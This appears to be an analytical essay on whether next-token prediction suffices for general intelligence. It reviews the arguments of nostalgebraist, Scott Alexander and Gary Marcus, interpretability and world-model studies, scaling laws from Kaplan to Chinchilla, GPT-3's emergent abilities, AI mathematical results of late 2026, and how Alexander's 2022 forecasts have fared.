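In 2019, the blogger and AI researcher nostalgebraist made a case that doesn't require people and GPT-2 to be alike. Around 2001, researchers could hardly get a neural network to form the English past tense. When children make mistakes, they apply the rule to an exception and say "eated", while the networks produced blends such as "ated". In a 2001 book, Marcus surveyed 21 of these networks and concluded that the ones that worked best had some way of applying a rule to a variable, such as adding "-ed" to any verb, even if their designers hadn't intended it.

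GPT-2 got verb endings and agreement right across long sentences and could imitate Nabokov after extra training on his books. By then Marcus was arguing that such networks had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. nostalgebraist answered that either GPT-2 did this indirectly or writing fluent English doesn't require it, and that linguists would learn something important in either case.

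Alexander also tried GPT-2 on the wug test, in which a child hears about one "wug" and has to say what two are called. The results were ambiguous. This fits badly with the view that GPT-2 and people differ only in degree, since a weak human writer struggles to keep a long essay coherent well before having trouble with plurals.

About a year later, nostalgebraist reviewed his own post. He still believed that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language, and that scholars who had argued over what language requires should revisit their arguments. He had become much less confident that the transformer, GPT-2's network design, was specially suited to language. In 2020, OpenAI had shown that the same design did well on images, video and mathematics, and its results suggested that an older design might have matched GPT-2 with far more computation and data. He also admitted that he had overstated how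 closely recent networks resembled the ones Marcus had wanted in 2001, with a lot of human knowledge built in.

### The training and the thought

Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026) is more careful than the 2019 essay about what people and models are supposed to have in common. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and it gave them a way to learn from experience, which Alexander takes to be mostly predicting sensations. Someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or predicting sensations. In this comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to learning from experience. On this view, calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with what it does when it works on a problem.

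The distinction between how a model is trained and what it learns is sound, and would hold even if predictive processing turned out to be false. The claim that people are predictors too depends on neuroscience that is still unsettled. The distinction also doesn't tell us whether a particular model learned a working method or memorized answers.

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which it has. Alexander's example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Suppose lines can have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, while adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, which does not. A person can see the space left on the line, but the model receives only a sequence of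 numbers standing for tokens. It has to work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract the number of characters already used, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word.

The researchers found ten internal features that respond to different stretches of the line. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. The ten features together trace a curve through a six-dimensional space, and the position along the curve gives the character count. Another curve represents the line width. Parts of the network called attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Several heads tuned to different distances give a precise estimate of the space left, which the model combines with the length of the next word.

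Gurnee and colleagues then changed the count inside the model, and its decision about the line break changed too. This is stronger evidence than the brain recordings, because Goldstein's team could only observe correlations. Gurnee's study also shows that correlations can mislead, since a linear formula could recover the character count from the network's activity almost perfectly even though the network stores the count along a curve.

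Alexander is right that this mechanism is nothing like looking up which token usually follows another. The researchers also compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The two systems encode position in similar ways, but a person breaking a line can see how much room is left. The task is also narrow, and models do it very well, which may be why the mechanism was so clean.

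### Boards and street maps

Marcus complained that language models lack a world model, and counting characters is far from having one. Board games are a better test, because researchers know exactly what the correct model is. In 2023 a team led by Kenneth Li used the game Othello to test whether a GPT-type network that learned from lists of moves would also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2. After training the models to predict the next move, they recovered the board layout from the models' internal features with up to 99% accuracy.

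Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked for more than a readable board. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Say that a sequence of turns s brings a taxi to intersection q. The network has the right map if, for every such s and q,

L(model, s) = L(streets, q),

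where the left side is the set of routes the network might continue with and the right side is the set that the streets allow. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network which is exactly right about every next turn meets this condition. That is a version, for simple worlds, of Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction amounts to understanding.

Being nearly right guarantees much less. Imagine a kind of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full, though it has no information about the board. So the researchers also tested longer continuations, checking whether the model allowed the same onward journeys after two routes to the same street corner, and different ones after routes to different corners.

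The taxi networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the longer tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. The networks' route-finding broke down when the researchers added detours. The researchers found similar incoherence in networks trained on Othello. This is compatible with Yuan and Søgaard's result, because a network can hold information about the board without using it consistently.

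In 2022 Alexander had said that people have world models only in the sense that messy habits of thought sometimes approximate one. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect map, since most New Yorkers couldn't draw one, but a weaker reply to the networks' failure on detours, which an experienced driver can handle. However, the networks were trained only on directions, so their failure doesn't show that a model trained on much broader text must fail the same way.

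### How many words it takes

People also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child who hears 15,000 words a day, a round figure for illustration, has heard about 27 million by her fifth birthday. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contain nearly 7 billion words, at six characters each including the space, or about 250 times as many. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens, thousands of times the child's total.

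The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the child also sees, touches and asks questions, and she starts with a brain that evolution shaped. GPT-2 could also learn something from a small sample once it had learned English. The 10 megabytes of French it learned from are less than the child hears in four months. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain if GPT-2 was simply a weaker brain learning in the same way. Children either start with more structure, get more from each experience or use a better learning rule. Nativists such as Marcus would expect the first.

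### What the argument can do without

The case for general learning depends on prediction building internal methods that work on new problems. The line-break study shows a model building such a method for one small skill, but the taxi networks show that a model can predict well without one. The case doesn't require models to learn from as few words as children, make childlike mistakes or store numbers as neurons do. A slow learner can still learn a great deal from enough text.

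The human analogy also served as an existence proof in 2019. If the brain becomes generally intelligent mainly by predicting its input, then prediction is enough for general intelligence, and the remaining questions are about size and data. But the neuroscience is unsettled, so this argument is only as strong as the theory of predictive processing. Training larger models and measuring what they could do was a better way at the time to find out how far text prediction would go.

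## What the trend with size showed

In February 2019, there were four data points for judging where text prediction was heading. Radford and colleagues had trained versions of GPT-2 with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters and tested each on the same collections of text. On one of these, the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 65.9 for the smallest model to 47.3, 40.3 and then 35.8 for the largest. The largest model was still improving when training stopped.

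Extending the trend in the four points to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives forecasts that were too optimistic. On a plot of log perplexity against log size, a straight line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models reaches a perplexity of about 12 at GPT-3's size. A power law in the average penalty, through the same two models, reaches about 15. GPT-3 actually scored 20.5, which still beat the previous record by 15 points. A forecaster could hardly have told from four points which curve to prefer.

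Researchers had found regular trends before, though not for models like GPT-2. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained recurrent networks, an older design, on growing samples of text. The loss (the average penalty) fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.066 for predicting words. At that rate, halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much text. Better designs lowered the loss but did not make it fall faster as the data grew. As late as September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* noted that nobody had yet found a formula for predicting the effect of model size.

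### A law for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published such a law for language models in January 2020. They trained networks of GPT-2's design with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Given enough data and training time, the loss per token followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary. Using the models' full sizes as an approximation, the law gives

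GPT-2: (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

GPT-3: (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 ≈ 1.60.

So it should take about 117 times the parameters to lower the loss by about 30%. Perplexity would fall from ten to five, which is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens instead of ten.

The prediction held up well for a model more than a hundred times larger than any Kaplan's team had fitted. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and found that the loss stayed close to the expected curve over another hundredfold increase in computation. That curve, which relates loss to computation, gives GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73, 25% below GPT-2's. The formula for size gives a lower figure because it applies to models trained until they stop improving, and OpenAI stopped earlier to save computation.

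No such law can hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Their advice on how to spend a larger budget failed sooner. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

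L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, the next term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the last is the cost of too little training data. Making a model larger does nothing to reduce the last term. With ten times the computation, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's team would have multiplied each by about 3.2. Part of the disagreement came from a training schedule that Kaplan's team had kept the same for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

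To test their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other teams that also found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. By this standard GPT-3 was badly undertrained, with fewer than two tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. The parameter counts people had been using to compare models were a poor guide without the amount of training data.

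### From loss to abilities

A forecaster in 2020 could predict GPT-3's loss quite well, but not what the model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes and tested them few-shot, typically with 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt and no change to the parameters. On many tasks, scores rose smoothly with size. On the reading-comprehension test where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with them. On other tasks, the improvement was hard to predict from the smaller models' scores.

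| Task, with examples in the prompt | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit addition | About half right | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | Under 10% | About 25% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, hardest round) | About chance (33%) | Nearly halfway from chance to the record |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | About 0 | About 0 |

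Memorization doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating its answers.

A jump like this can come from steady improvement at the individual steps of a task. Suppose a sum takes four steps and the answer counts only if all four are right. As a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 95%, the share of sums it gets right rises from 6% to 81%. This helps a forecaster only if they know which steps the task requires and can measure smaller models' accuracy on each one.

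People tried to extrapolate the task scores anyway. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a forum post, extended GPT-3's results one benchmark at a time, partly by eye. Its author expected scores on trivia questions to keep improving steadily and scores on reading comprehension and translation to level off. He or she also warned that extending the curves over many orders of magnitude was dangerous.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" provided a more striking example in 2021. It introduced a set of competition problems and estimated that, if the trend with size continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. A PhD student scored about 40%, and an olympiad competitor about 90%. Nobody has built a model nearly that large, yet AI systems now prove theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove. The estimate assumed that only size would change,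 but developers also found better ways to train and use models. This is a useful warning to both sceptics and enthusiasts, because a trend with size can be a poor guide to progress when other things are changing too.

### Gwern and nostalgebraist on GPT-3

When GPT-3 appeared, Alexander described it as GPT-2 but bigger. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), a reading of his essay, he says that Gwern Branwen and nostalgebraist disagree strongly about what GPT-3 means and that he doesn't know enough to settle the disagreement.

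Before GPT-3, Gwern thought that the gains from scaling were already shrinking and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 changed his mind, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he defended the view that general abilities emerge when simple networks and training tasks are scaled far enough. According to the strong form of this view, researchers need only find a design that scales and then train ever larger versions of it. In a weaker form, which he attributed to DeepMind, they still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind before scaling it.

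His explanation of why a small drop in loss could matter is the best part of the essay. A model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together, and each of these lowers the loss a lot. The remaining patterns are rare and difficult to learn. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random after the name Janelle makes an error any reader would notice, but fixing it lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story lowers it even less. On this account, the last small improvements in prediction require most of what people call intelligence.

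Gwern also mixed up units when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or by 25%. The correction helps his argument, because on his curve another thousandfold increase in computation would lower the loss by 28%, slightly more than the drop that came with GPT-3's new abilities. He said he didn't know what those further gains would bring, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

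nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities. He doubted that models would get smarter fast enough for this to matter. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the computation, the scaling laws are important. If it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, they aren't.

He also doubted that few-shot tests measured intelligence. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been given extra training on each task. He argued that either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts brought out, or the extra size had added very little. The blogger janus had found that examples helped GPT-3 translate mainly by making it clear that the user wanted a translation. So a larger model may score higher partly because it is better at identifying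 the task from the prompt.

This was a sound criticism of the evidence, and it applies to much of the 2020 enthusiasm. His forecast has proved less accurate. He expected larger models to be useful but banal, weak at abstract reasoning, and no smarter in kind than GPT-2. When he published the draft four months after writing it, he no longer fully endorsed it. He had learned that in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

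### The argument from brain size

In his June 2022 reply to Marcus, Alexander argued from scale. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 had about 100 billion and reasoned better. He said nobody knows how many parameters a brain has, but gave 100 trillion as an "irresponsible" answer. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller. He saw no way to conclude from this progression that a brain-sized model would fail.

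This argument works as a reply to Marcus, for the same reason that GPT-2's mistakes were weak evidence against scaling. It is a much weaker reason to expect success at 100 trillion parameters. That figure roughly matches the number of synapses in the human cortex, about 150 trillion, but a synapse may do more or less than a parameter. One rough estimate that counts only the brain's language areas gives 400 to 700 billion. The two counts differ by a factor of more than 200.

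The scaling laws also don't support treating 100 trillion parameters as a finishing line. Kaplan's formula gives a loss of about 0.99 at that size, but the size is far past the point where his team expected its formulas to break down. At the ratio of training tokens to parameters that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, the model would also need 2 quadrillion tokens, nearly 7,000 times what GPT-3 had. The PhD student and the olympiad competitor have brains of about the same size, so the large gap between their MATH scores must come from something else, such as training.

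Alexander's better evidence was about brains in general. Human brains are bigger than chimpanzee brains, and the two species split only a few million years ago, which left little time for a fundamentally new design to evolve. When one brain area dies, another can often take over its work, which suggests that the areas begin fairly alike. He took this to mean that more of the same tissue, with more experience, might be enough to produce human intelligence. But evolution can change how a brain learns without redesigning it.

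### What AI can do in late 2026, and why

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades or longer. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the result came with a computer-checked proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the main algorithm for a separate refutation of the same hypothesis without human input. P versus NP, the problem in Alexander's 2019 thought experiment, is still open.

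His thought experiment had no way to tell good proofs from bad ones, but proof checkers can do this by testing every step against fixed rules. Developers can therefore reward a model for proofs that pass, rather than for text that merely resembles a proof. Models can also write out long chains of reasoning, try several approaches and run programs as they work. GPT-2's training included none of these methods, and they don't follow from the scaling laws published in 2020.

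Next-token prediction still contributed substantially, because training on checked answers works only if the model sometimes gets one right. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, there is almost nothing to reinforce, but once in a hundred is plenty. Prediction on a huge amount of text gets a model to that point. Because the later training multiplies what the earlier training built, there is no good way to say what percentage of the result belongs to each.

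In the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis, one network and one training task are enough. The history is evidence against this version because the successful systems also learned from other kinds of training.

If checked answers explain much of the recent progress, models should improve fastest where checking is easy. A proof either passes the checker or fails, but the quality of a business plan may take years to show. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect rapid progress and call AI transformative, but they think people and organizations will determine how quickly its effects arrive. Because of this gap between tasks, results in mathematics are a poor basis for predicting performance in management or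 politics, even though they show that these systems can reason through hard problems.

### Alexander's forecasts from 2022

Unlike the 2019 essay, the reply to Marcus ended with probabilities for its predictions. Two had a deadline of 2030, and three were about whatever system most people eventually agree is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Prediction | Probability | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
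| A language model significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Met in substance |
| A language model with few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Undecided, close to met |
| AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Undecided |
| It will also do so without a shift to the deliberately added symbolic systems Marcus favours | 66% | Undecided |
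| It will need no further paradigm shift at all, beyond things like sensors and longer inputs | 40% | Undecided, looking unlikely |

The first prediction was safe, since Marcus already expected models to improve. Whether the second came true depends on what counts as "few". *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models still occasionally get its easy questions wrong, but it didn't compare them with ten-year-olds.

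Each of the last three estimates adds a condition to the one before, so subtracting them gives the probability of each separate case. Alexander gave 24% to AGI that descends from GPT-3 but needs the kind of symbolic component Marcus would add, 26% to AGI that needs some other new paradigm, and 40% to AGI that needs neither. Events so far look most like the 26% case, since Alexander now counts chain of thought as a new paradigm.

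Proof checkers make the fourth prediction harder to grade. They are symbolic programs written by people, the sort that Marcus says neural networks need. But a mathematician who uses a proof checker still has the same kind of brain, and in these systems the network produces the reasoning and the checker tests it. If the first widely accepted AGI relies on such tools, Alexander and Marcus could both claim to be right, because the prediction doesn't specify whether a tool outside the network counts.
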